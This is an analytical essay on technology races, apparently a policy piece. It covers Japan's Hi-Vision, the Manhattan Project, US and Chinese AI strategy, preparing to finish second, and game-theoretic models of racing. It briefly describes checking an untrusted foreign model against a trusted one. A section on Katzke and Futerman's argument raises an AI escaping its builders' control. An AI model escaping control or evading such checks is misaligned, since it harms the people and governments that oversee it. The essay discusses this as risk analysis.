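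Europe dropped its system in June 1993. Japan found it much harder to change course. In February 1994 Akimasa Egawa, the official in charge of broadcasting, said that Hi-Vision was becoming obsolete and that Japan should switch quickly. NHK and the manufacturers protested at once, and Egawa withdrew the proposal. The industry had sold only 15,000 high-definition sets in 1993, when a 32-inch Sony set cost about $13,000. But NHK wanted to protect its investment and talked of waiting until 2005 or 2007 for the next system. NHK's attitude changed only in 1997, when new managers took over.

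In late 1998 an analyst told the Los Angeles Times that Japan was four or five years behind the United States and Britain in digital television. Viewers who had paid $4,000 for a Hi-Vision set didn't want to buy another, and small stations said they couldn't afford the new equipment.

Choosing analogue in the 1960s was reasonable, since nothing else worked. Japan's mistake was to keep defending it after something better had appeared. This set Japan back by years, but its television industry survived. Sony and Matsushita kept competing in digital television abroad, and Japan started digital high-definition broadcasts by satellite in December 2000.

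### How the Manhattan Project kept several routes open

The American effort to build an atomic bomb was also a race against a German programme that the Americans believed might be ahead. In May 1942 the American project's scientific leaders had five possible ways of making the explosive material. Three separated a rare form of uranium using centrifuges, diffusion through a barrier, or magnets. The other two made plutonium in reactors that used graphite or heavy water. None was clearly the best, so the leaders recommended pursuing all five.

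The Manhattan Project dropped the centrifuge before the end of 1942 and added thermal diffusion in 1944. No single method of separating uranium worked well enough, so the project passed the uranium through three processes in turn. The project also needed a second bomb design. In 1944 scientists at Los Alamos found that plutonium from the project's reactors would go off too early in a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of uranium or plutonium into another. A small group had been studying implosion, which squeezes a ball of plutonium from all sides, and the laboratory reorganised itself around that method within weeks. The United States dropped a gun-type uranium bomb on Hiroshima and a plutonium implosion bomb on Nagasaki.

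German physicists, by contrast, rejected graphite, partly because of measurements on impure samples. They came to depend on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that saboteurs and bombers attacked.

Fear of coming second widened the American search because one owner paid for all the routes and would benefit whichever one worked. In the earlier example, a single owner of both companies would put one on each route and raise the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.76. The American government could have tested its methods one after another for less money, but that would have taken longer. It could also afford the duplication. The project cost about $2 billion, which no private company of the time would have risked on a weapon that might not work.

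### Has AI research narrowed?

Nearly every leading developer now builds large language models, which learn by predicting text and then improve through further training. Some evidence suggests that research had begun to narrow before these models became popular. *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) analysed the topics of AI papers in a large public archive and found that their variety had stopped growing. Papers involving private companies were less varied than academic ones but more influential, and company researchers concentrated on methods that need a lot of data and computing power.

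Hardware also pushes rivals toward a single technical path. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that an idea can win because it suits the available chips, whatever its other merits. Neural networks, the basis of today's AI, made slow progress for decades until researchers began running them on chips designed for video games. Chipmakers now design for the neural networks that companies already use, which makes other ideas slower and more expensive to test.

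In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the success of ever-larger models had led everyone to do the same thing, so that there were more companies than ideas. Sutskever runs a competing laboratory that presents itself as more original, so he had a commercial interest in making this claim. But researchers without such an interest also doubted that larger models would be enough. In a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

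Companies that agreed with them could still have been right to take the same route as their rivals, since the best available route can still be more likely to fail than succeed. Brookings reports that university researchers, who might otherwise try other routes, lack the computing power that companies have, and that American companies now share less of their research with them.

The label "large language model" also covers real changes of direction, such as reasoning models like OpenAI's o1 and agents that use software for hours at a time. Some well-known researchers have abandoned large language models for other approaches. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, left at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds "world models", which learn how the physical world behaves.

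### What the spending commits companies to

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases, along with some items unrelated to AI. The leases run for up to 30 years, while the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, is only nine years old.

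Executives have explained this spending much as the theory of waiting would predict, by saying in effect that waiting for better information had little value to them. In 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the risk of investing too little was far greater than the risk of investing too much. A year later Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but being too slow to build superintelligence would be worse.

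The money ties these companies to large-scale computing much more than to language models. A data centre with a good power supply can run any kind of AI, and the same chips can train a language model or a robot. Chips also wear out or become obsolete within several years, so their owners have regular chances to change direction. The companies would be in trouble if a new method did the same work with a hundredth of the computing power and demand didn't grow enough to use the rest. They might then be tempted to defend their data centres as NHK defended Hi-Vision, although a rival with fewer data centres would have no reason to join them.

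### American and Chinese bets

Chinese companies have far less to spend. Alibaba, one of the biggest, plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Brookings noted in April that four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. On the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), technology policy expert R. David Edelman says American laboratories are "chasing the prize" while the Chinese are "wiring the factory floor".

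Chinese developers are betting partly on efficiency. Many of their models use only some of their parameters for each piece of text, which saves computing power. DeepSeek and Moonshot have each developed ways to process long documents with fewer computing resources, and Alibaba compresses its models by storing their numbers less precisely. American companies use such techniques too, but Brookings says they are more central to Chinese research, largely because Chinese developers need them more.

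China is also betting on robots. The Chinese company Unitree said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and robotics is a main target of a new $138 billion state investment fund. The United States has strong robotics companies too, but they may struggle to manufacture on the same scale.

The route example suggests why a weaker rival would behave like this. If a company has so few chips compared with its rival that it would win only one tie in five, following the rival onto A is worth 0.12, while taking B is worth about 0.21. American export controls may therefore have increased the variety of AI research, although that was not their purpose.

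The technical differences between American and Chinese AI are easy to exaggerate. China's leading models are still large language models, and their developers train them partly on the outputs of American models, which keeps the two countries on much the same technical path. China could also commit fully to the compute-heavy approach if its chips improve, because it has the electricity. It added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, and over four years it has added as much capacity as the entire American grid has.

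### The common path has worked

AI's progress in 2026 is the best defense of concentrating on one technical path. The writer Benjamin Todd had predicted a top score of 32% on the FrontierMath problems by the end of the year, which was more optimistic than most forecasts. Models reached 94% by September, as Todd recounts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In December, Anthropic published a five-page paper by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported the result in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026). These results would probably have come later if companies had spread their money evenly over many approaches.

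Success on one path also makes the alternatives less valuable. If route A works with probability 0.9 instead of 0.6, having someone work on route B adds only 4 percentage points to the chance of success, instead of 16. But success at mathematics doesn't show whether the same path leads to AI that people can control. If language models share a flaw that makes them hard to control, every developer who builds them will have that problem, and the prize for speed gives none of them much reason to look for a slower route that avoids it.

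A second reply is that two rivals are too few to represent the AI industry. If two companies are already on A, a third would expect 0.20 from joining them and 0.24 from taking B, so it takes B. More generally, *The road not taken* (Letina, 2016) finds that a merger reduces both the variety of projects and the amount of duplicated work, and an earlier version of the paper shows that adding firms increases both.

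Letina also finds that fiercer competition between firms increases the variety of approaches they pursue. In the example, both companies stay on A only because they would split the prize without a price war if both succeeded. If a price war would leave each with less than about 44% of the prize, one of them does better by switching to B. AI companies already face this pressure, as they have been cutting prices steeply.

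But adding rivals does less to encourage long shots. Suppose B has only a 5% chance of working. With a dozen companies in the race, joining the other 11 on A is worth 0.05, while trying B alone is worth about 0.02. B would become the better choice only with at least 29 companies. A dozen or more developers could therefore all sensibly build language models, while nobody with much computing power tested the less promising ideas. Brookings recommends that the American government give university researchers large-scale computing power for long-term work with no immediate commercial payoff, which would let those researchers test such ideas.

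## What does preparing to finish second involve?

Preparing to finish second means securing a good share of AI's benefits even if somebody else builds the best models. The most detailed plan for a country that still hopes to win is *What If China Wins the AI Race?*, which the computer scientist Sebastian Elbaum and the China specialist Adam Segal published in Foreign Affairs in June 2025. Some of their measures would help American developers keep selling their models even if Chinese ones are better. Others would let American hospitals and banks use Chinese models safely and switch away from them quickly.

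| Measure | Loss it limits | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compare models on transparency, running cost and ease of modification, as well as ability | American developers lose customers once their models stop topping the rankings | Little money, but buyers may distrust tests that a seller's government promotes |
| Agree on common interfaces | Users get stuck with one country's models | American developers lose customers who stayed only because leaving was hard |
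| Put a layer of software between applications and models | One model changes or disappears, and everything built on it fails | More software to maintain, and less use of features that only one model has |
| Check a foreign model against a trusted one | Wrong or manipulated answers do harm | Higher costs and slower answers |
| Set rules for sharing data instead of banning it | Foreign models work poorly for American users | Risks to privacy, and a better model for the rival |

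The new comparisons could backfire. Chinese open-weight models are cheap to run and easy to modify, so a ranking that counted those qualities might currently favour them. The ranking would also depend on the details of the test. In September 2025, CAISI found that one OpenAI model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar work.

Elbaum and Segal want Washington to lead an effort at the International Organization for Standardization to agree on how software sends requests to a model. Developers have already done part of this themselves. DeepSeek, for example, accepts requests in OpenAI's format. Elbaum and Segal also want American companies to cut prices and reduce the retraining that a new customer needs.

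### Using a model you don't trust

A hospital might find that the best model for diagnosis is Chinese. Elbaum and Segal suggest giving each case to that model and to a weaker model the hospital trusts. An "adjudication system" would compare the two answers, warn the user about possible errors and block answers that seem wrong.

Suppose the Chinese model misjudges 5% of scans and the trusted one 15%. If each scan has a yes-or-no answer and the two models' mistakes are independent, they would disagree on 185 scans in every 1,000. If a radiologist settled all of those correctly, errors would fall from the Chinese model's 50 to seven or eight. But the Chinese model would already have been right on about 142 of the 185, so most of the radiologist's reviews would only confirm its answer.

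The benefit would be smaller if the two models made the same mistakes, which is likely when developers train on similar data and on each other's outputs. Because checking is slow and expensive, Elbaum and Segal would start with the uses where a bad answer does the most harm, such as medical diagnosis, fraud detection and traffic control.

Their most controversial proposal is that American hospitals should use a Chinese diagnostic tool if it were far more accurate than any American one, even at the risk of sharing patients' information. Hospitals could remove names, replace sensitive details with fake ones, or use differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the results reveal almost nothing about any one person. All of these protections can make the data less useful for training.

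American law makes such sharing difficult. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts deals that give Chinese companies access to health data on more than 10,000 Americans, even if the data is anonymous. A hospital could avoid the problem by adapting an open-weight model on its own computers. That option would disappear if Chinese developers stopped releasing their best models.

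### A hospital changes models

Suppose a hospital group has 40 applications that depend on one country's model, for tasks ranging from drafting referral letters to sorting scans by urgency, and one morning the supplier cuts it off. Rewriting each application for a different model takes 15 days of staff time, and checking that it is safe takes another ten. Ten people do this work. Until they finish, other staff have to do the applications' tasks by hand, and the group loses the equivalent of 30 days of staff time every working day.

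In this example, which uses invented figures, a hospital team with a common interface can switch models by changing one connector, which takes 20 days of staff time, instead of rewriting 40 applications. It still has to check every application, because two models can give very different answers to the same request. If the team also keeps a second model connected and tests it regularly, it needs only two days of final checks per application.

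| | No common interface | Common interface | Common interface and tested backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting (staff days) | 600 | 20 | 0 |
| Checking (staff days) | 400 | 400 | 80 |
| Working days until finished | 100 | 42 | 8 |
| Total cost, including lost work (staff days) | 4,000 | 1,680 | 320 |
| Cost of preparation per year (staff days) | 0 | 50 | 150 |

The interface saves 2,320 staff days in an emergency and requires 50 a year, so it is worthwhile if the yearly chance of a cut-off is above about 2%. Adding the backup is worthwhile above about 7%. If the hospital could keep the old model running until the new one was ready, it would lose no work, and the thresholds would rise to about 9% and 29%.

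The common interface is therefore an inexpensive precaution, but most of the protection against a sudden cut-off comes from having a tested alternative. Washington could spare each hospital the expense of writing its own medical tests by paying for shared ones. A common interface also doesn't guarantee that the hospital has suitable computers. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that Amazon's new model works with the usual software for running open models, but Amazon optimised it for its own chips, so running it elsewhere might be harder at first.

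### What can a runner-up buy?

The price of a given level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tracked the cheapest way to reach particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

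Prices fall fastest just after a capability appears, by about 66% a quarter. Two years later, they fall by about 32% a quarter. At the initial rate, a task that costs $10 when only the best model can do it would cost about $1.16 six months later and 13 cents after a year. Buyers who wait a few months therefore get most of the saving in dollars.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that prices are falling more slowly, by a factor of five to ten each year. Neither figure measures how fast the cost of finished work is falling, because a company must also pay people to check the answers. Some of today's prices may also be low only because investors are covering developers' losses.

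Cheap AI helps a runner-up only if somebody will sell it. The economist Alex Tabarrok points out in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) that the leaders' own models are also getting cheaper at any given level of performance, which makes open models less of a threat to them. He was writing about competition between companies, but the same price decline means that a country in second place may get its best bargains from the leader. If the leader refuses to sell, the country needs models it can run itself. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reported that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

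Ergo, an open-weight model that Amazon released on December 1, 2026, shows what second-best AI can do. A group of companies with more than $20 million in yearly revenue needs a separate agreement to sell it as a service. In one of Amazon's private coding tests, Ergo passed 65.4% of tasks at $1.41 each, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85.3% at about ten times the cost.

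Ergo's failures reduce the saving. If checking is free and a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt, each success costs about $2.20 with Ergo and $16.50 with Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 becomes cheaper once a person's time to check each attempt costs more than about $40. Ergo's cost per success is also higher than estimated here if it keeps failing the same hard tasks.

How far Ergo lags behind the frontier varies widely by task. Amazon (2026) reports that it matched the leaders on a public software test, scoring 74.2% against 75.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. On Amazon's own test of very long tasks, Ergo scored 20.5% and Fable 5.2 scored 72.6%. But GPT-5.5, the leading American model in CAISI's April comparison, scored only 7.3% on the long tasks. A buyer who waited until December could therefore download a model that was better at long tasks than the one OpenAI was selling in the spring. The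 long-task results may favor Ergo because they come from Amazon's own test.

Semafor's *US should prepare for possibility of losing AI race to China* (2025) covered Elbaum and Segal's article and cited a Hugging Face executive's call for more Western focus on "cheap, powerful, yet compute-efficient models". Ergo is close to that description. An American company worried about relying on Kimi could keep Ergo as a backup, though Kimi K3.1 Pro still beats Ergo on several public tests.

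### Microsoft's deliberate lag

A fast follower deliberately stays just behind the leader, or copies it quickly. In April 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told CNBC that Microsoft's strategy was to "play a very tight second", because it was cheaper to build a model three to six months after the leaders.

Microsoft still follows this policy, although the gap it describes has narrowed. On December 7, 2026, Suleyman said the company's own models were deliberately two or three months behind because being at the absolute frontier cost too much. *微软AI掌门苏莱曼：自研模型落后前沿两三个月是刻意为之，因跑在最前面太贵* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, also reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called being three to six months behind a very good position, provided the company used only 5% to 20% as much computing power as its rivals.

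Microsoft can wait because it has a royalty-free licence to OpenAI's models until 2032, a kind of contract few other runners-up have. It has also invested in OpenAI and Anthropic and sells their models through its cloud. If OpenAI wins, Microsoft's customers can still buy the winning model from Microsoft.

Second place was only partly Microsoft's choice. The Chinese financial news agency 财联社 reports in *不追求最前沿！微软AI负责人：落后顶尖模型三个月是刻意为之* (2026) that an agreement with OpenAI barred Microsoft from developing its own AGI until the companies renegotiated it in 2025. Suleyman set up a new research team that November.

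Microsoft has since prepared for the possibility that its partners will become less helpful. In July, *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company had begun using its own models for some features. Ali Farhadi, who leads Microsoft's superintelligence team, called self-sufficiency a long-term mission in an interview for *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026). In October, Suleyman told staff that a new base model, MAI-Base-2, had outperformed the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a quarter of the training compute, according to *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (凤凰网, 2026).

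That comparison covered only the first stage of training, and Suleyman had a reason to encourage his staff. A company that had tried and failed to catch up might also call its lag deliberate. But Microsoft's products fit its stated policy. The company says its coding model, MAI Code 2, has 98% of the performance of OpenAI's flagship for about 40% of the price.

### Promises to let others win

OpenAI made a more generous promise in its 2018 charter. If a project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter suggested this might apply once the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

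As of late 2026, OpenAI has never stood aside for a rival. Some people in the industry would say the two-year condition is close to being met. Suleyman, for example, expects AI to outperform people at most digital knowledge work by 2028. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and how likely it is to succeed. It has also taken tens of billions of dollars from investors, who would have good reason to object if it stood aside.

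The promise could have made the race safer if rivals had believed it, because a developer that expects help has less need to skimp on safety. For rivals to believe it, OpenAI would have needed an outside judge to decide when the condition was met, and an agreement on what its staff and shareholders would receive afterwards.

Anthropic gave up a chance to be first. It had a version of Claude ready in the summer of 2022 but chose not to release it, partly because it didn't want to speed up the race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published the same month, it explained that the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed.

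Anthropic didn't hold back for long. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as better than GPT-4 on most common tests, and by late 2026 it was leading the race that Amodei wanted to slow. Holding back a model probably helped ChatGPT become the best-known chatbot, but it didn't keep Anthropic from catching up. It gave the world a few extra months at most, because OpenAI was free to go ahead.

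### Countries that can't lead

Most countries have no realistic chance of building the best models. Chatham House expects many of them to seek more control over their AI, even if it is more expensive or less mature. It also thinks rising defence budgets could help smaller countries' AI companies grow, as Cold War military contracts helped Silicon Valley. A government might instead build its own models so that foreign suppliers can't cut off its access, or adapt the best foreign model.

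South Korea has chosen to build its own national models. In August 2025 its government selected five teams to develop them, planning to keep only two, and set a target of at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. In January 2026 it dropped the internet company Naver, partly because Naver's model contained a component that Alibaba had trained and so was not considered independent enough.

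A model that Koreans trained themselves is hard for a foreign government to take away. But a model that scores 95% as high as the leader on an easy test can still be far worse at hard tasks, and the target changes every few months. South Korea must also keep paying for a model that its companies might not choose if they could buy any model. It can bear the cost more easily than most countries because Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the world's high-bandwidth memory.

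Singapore mostly adapts models developed elsewhere. Its national programme, AI Singapore, develops SEA-LION, a family of open models for Southeast Asian languages such as Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. The programme trained the first versions from scratch but built later ones on Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen. The government announced S$70 million for this work in 2023, a tiny sum compared with the cost of frontier development.

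AI Singapore can change the underlying model because its most valuable assets are its collection of local text and its tests of how well a model handles local languages, both of which remain useful whoever wins. The weakness is hardware, because Singapore is one of the countries that now need American licences for advanced chips, even if it chooses a Chinese model.

### When preparation fails

These strategies work if a country can survive finishing second. The leader can make that much harder by cutting off access, and the damage depends on what it withholds. It can shut off a closed model in a day, but a model the country has already downloaded will keep working as it becomes outdated. If the leader refuses to sell chips, the country can't serve more users or train a replacement.

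At the recent pace of progress, a country stuck with a downloaded model would be about as far behind after six months as a developer with a six-month lag is today. It would have time to find another supplier or improve the model on its own. If research sped up tenfold, the gap would be ten times as wide over the same period. The country could still run its hospitals with the old model, but it might have no defence against cyberattacks from a much more capable rival.

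Controlling something the leader needs can protect a country better than any software. The Netherlands has no frontier developer, but the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. In 2025 China used its control of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, to win concessions from Washington. Elbaum and Segal pay little attention to this kind of bargaining power, perhaps because the United States already has so much of it. By their figures, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have more than 60% of the world's cloud market, compared with Alibaba's 4%. Even if the best models were Chinese, American companies could earn money by hosting the open ones.

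In the Daily Caller, Picarsic and de La Bruyère fear a quieter defeat, in which everyone has to build on Chinese AI. Common interfaces and backup models would also help against that if countries adopted them early enough. But none of these preparations would stop a rival that could dominate everyone by force.

### Does planning for second make it more likely?

In the simple contest between two rivals, the side that made second place more comfortable tried less hard, and its chance of winning fell from 50% to 37.5%. Microsoft likewise seems to spend less on reaching the frontier than it otherwise might, because it can sell OpenAI's models.

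In a country, the people who prepare for second place are mostly not the people trying to win. Hospital engineers who test a backup model aren't taking time away from research at OpenAI. But if hospitals can switch easily to Alibaba, OpenAI would lose customers faster if it fell behind, so portability makes second place better for the country and worse for the company. By increasing the advantage of winning, portability could push American developers to race harder, at greater risk to safety.

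Some preparations do conflict with winning. Sharing American patients' data with a Chinese developer would improve its model, and every hospital that bought a Chinese model would take revenue from an American developer. A government might also use a good backup plan as an excuse to cut research. The US government could reduce these risks by starting with interfaces, shared tests and backup models. It could also limit data transfers to cases where the foreign model was clearly better and the hospital couldn't run it on its own computers.

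## Is aiming for victory in a rival's own interest?

Backup models and common interfaces do little to reassure anyone who thinks that the loser of the AI race will also lose its independence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made that case in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, arguing that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that the essay has reportedly been influential in American policy circles.

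### The case for victory

Aschenbrenner also thinks a large lead would make AI safer. A country could spend six months fixing a safety problem and still be in front if it led by two years, but not if it led by two months. Armstrong and co-authors' model supports this view, because the leader in it can be more cautious the further ahead it is. But a country that cuts corners to build such a lead has already taken some of the risks that the lead was supposed to prevent.

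Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed an "entente strategy" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would develop AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its rivals. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea to a draft from RAND. Amodei hoped the strategy would lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

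Amodei called for slower development in September 2026 but still held that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a slightly better model would bring military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to make those unimportant, he adds, we shouldn't assume that the United States would still control it.

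Anthropic describes a scenario for 2028 in which authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI and use the best models to automate repression. But its main advice is to stop making it easier for China to catch up, which wouldn't require American companies to develop AI any faster.

Prasad and Welch argue for competing in their reply to the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause for six months. They draw on the Second World War, in which Germany and Japan began with better weapons and tactics but the Allies had far larger economies. American car factories helped to produce tanks and aircraft. They think AI could move from civilian to military work even more easily. This is a good reason to want an economy that uses AI widely, but not necessarily a reason to reach each new capability first.

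The fear that China might use a brief lead to move against Taiwan rests on what Nick Mulder of Cornell University calls "temporal claustrophobia", the feeling among a declining nation's leaders that they must act now or never. But one of Mulder's examples is Japan, which attacked the United States in 1941 because its leaders expected their position to get worse. By the same reasoning, a growing American lead could also push Beijing to act before its own position worsened.

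### Do companies need to be in front?

AI companies also argue that only a developer at the frontier can shape safety practice and law. Since its early days, Anthropic has given this as a reason for building powerful models. Some evidence supports the argument. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a similar policy that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. In 2025 California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish such plans.

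But METR, which doesn't build frontier models, helped develop the idea behind these policies, and the European Union wrote its AI Act without having a leading developer. Governments also listen to several companies at once, so the argument supports being among the leaders more than being first. Publishing a plan puts a company at much less of a disadvantage than slowing down does. In Gan's model, a laboratory that slows down alone achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would.

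In a second version of their argument, the companies say that safety results from weak systems may not apply to stronger ones, and that the best models could do some of the safety research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept both points but reply that racing leaves less time to use those models. If development goes twice as fast, each generation is the best available for half as long before a more dangerous one replaces it. Safety tests are also much less useful if competition keeps a company from stopping when a model fails them.

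### Four versions of the same choice

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the decision to race as a game between two sides. They begin with the scores that an advocate of racing might give each outcome and then revise them three times. Higher scores are better, and their order matters more than their exact values.

| Version | Both hold back | Both race | One races alone | Its rival, holding back |
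|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advocates' view | 3 each | 2 each | 4 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 each | 1 each | 4 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 each | 1 each | 3 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 each | 1 each | 3 | 0 |

The advocates' view amounts to a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival holds back, a side gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Both sides therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Counting the dangers lowers the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, but doesn't change either side's choice, because 1 is still better than 0.

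In the third version, a side gets a payoff of 3 against a restrained rival whether it races or not. Racing is therefore never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Both sides could hold back, but only if each were completely certain that the other would, because any doubt would be a reason to race.

Mutual restraint becomes properly stable only in the last version, where a side that expects its rival to hold back scores 5 by doing the same and 3 by racing. If the scores are taken literally, a side should hold back when it sees more than a one in three chance that its rival will. For anyone who still believes in dominance, the lone racer's score can go back to 4. Mutual restraint is then still stable, but the threshold rises to one in two.

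The case against racing therefore depends more on the benefits of cooperation than on doubts about dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the score to 5 because cooperation could reduce AI's dangers and ease military tension. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue similarly in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published in *Just Security*, that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, doubts that China would really cooperate. It argues that China accepts the benefits of agreements but avoids their enforcement, so new rules would mostly restrain the United States. If so, Washington would be choosing between scores of 0 and 1, and should race.

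The scores also leave out any effect that one side's choice has on the other's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes a rival more likely to do so. Even in the second version, where racing is otherwise always the better choice, holding back is better if it makes the rival more than 33 percentage points more likely to hold back too. Setting a good example is unlikely to have that large an effect, but an agreement with inspections might.

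### When joining the race is worse than losing it

All four versions assume that a side whose rival is racing is better off racing too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum aren't sure of this, because human extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival. If a race between the two sides is worth −1 to each, racing is never better than holding back in the third version and is always worse in the fourth.

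With the lone racer's score at 4, as in the first two versions, the game is chicken. Each side wants to race if the other gives way, and to give way if the other races. Each therefore gains from appearing too committed to stop, for instance by spending so much money that turning back would be humiliating. Loud promises to win the AI race would make sense for either side, but could be disastrous if both made them.

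But even if a catastrophe would be worse than defeat, it isn't necessarily right to give way. The side that holds back still faces the danger its rival creates, so its choice should depend on how much danger it would add by joining. In the example from Roussel and colleagues, a second racer raised the risk only from 12% to 15%. With a winner's advantage of 1, holding back was better only if a catastrophe was more than 7.5 times as bad as victory was good. Someone who cares about the survival of humanity could easily think a catastrophe is that bad. A government that cares mainly about its own survival might not, since it could see conquest as nearly as final as extinction.

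### Katzke and Futerman's trap

Advocates of racing assume that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if both assumptions are true, a state that races endangers itself in three ways.

The rival might start a war. If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear weapons, that country would have a strong reason to attack the data centres before the superintelligence was built. It might use hackers or conventional missiles and hope the conflict stayed limited. A racing state would be safe from this only if its rivals didn't understand the threat, which contradicts the assumptions; if it could hide the project, which is unlikely for one so enormous; or if its rivals thought they could still win, which means the race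 is close and the state could lose.

The state could also lose control of an AI it built. An AI that could defeat China's armed forces would be just as dangerous to the United States if it escaped. Katzke and Futerman also think that AI could bring a decisive advantage only if it improved extremely quickly, which is when controlling it would be hardest.

Even if the state kept control of the AI, its own people could lose their freedom, and an American victory might end the democracy that the race was meant to protect. Whoever commanded the system would have as much power over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, and racing would encourage the government to build it in secret.

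If a country had an 80% chance (an invented figure) of getting past each of the three dangers, its chance of getting past all three would be 51%, and it would still have to finish first.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that rational states would prefer to stop together, and that inspectors could check that they had, because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. The claim about inspectors is the weakest part of their case. The best models of 2026 are commercial products, and a company can train the next one in the same data centres that serve its customers. If inspections are difficult, the dangers are just as serious but would be much harder to avoid.

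The argument also applies only to people who expect the winner to dominate. For those who expect smaller rewards, Mateusz, of the research group Convergence Analysis, suggests that if both countries race for dominance and neither can achieve it, they could end up in something like the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, with more dangerous weapons and no more security. He also doubts that being much stronger is enough to impose one's will, since the United States failed to do so in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

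### A footrace with a terrible second prize

After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, many Americans called for the United States to race harder. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argued the opposite in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets a bullet in the head. A runner who is nine and a half miles ahead should probably run, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race.

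Suppose dominating the rival is worth 1, being dominated is worth −4 and cancelling is worth 0. Racing is worth more than cancelling only if the chance of winning is above 80%. If defeat is only as bad as victory is good, a chance above 50% is enough. A country that fears defeat more therefore needs a larger lead before racing makes sense.

In economists' simple model of a contest for a prize of 100, two equal rivals each spend 25. If one side's effort counts four times as much as the other's, each spends only 16. Equal rivals waste the most by competing, so they have the most to gain from a truce. Without a truce, they also have the most reason to try hard, so this is an argument for a truce rather than for slowing down alone.

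Goldstein and Salib consider the objection that an AI race has "momentum", meaning that each extra bit of lead is worth more than the last. For example, an AI that is 5% better might bring 5% more of the world's output, and one that is 10% better might bring 20% more. They reply that the first steps ahead of an evenly matched rival would then be worth the least, and that the rival can match them. This reply is unconvincing if AI speeds up AI research, because a small early lead could then grow into a huge one, giving a country good reason to fight for it.

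The United States is also about half a year ahead of China and has most of the world's AI chips. An American official who put the chance of victory at 85% could accept the whole footrace argument and still want to race. China has more to gain from a truce than the United States does, but it can offer less in return.

### Is China racing to AGI?

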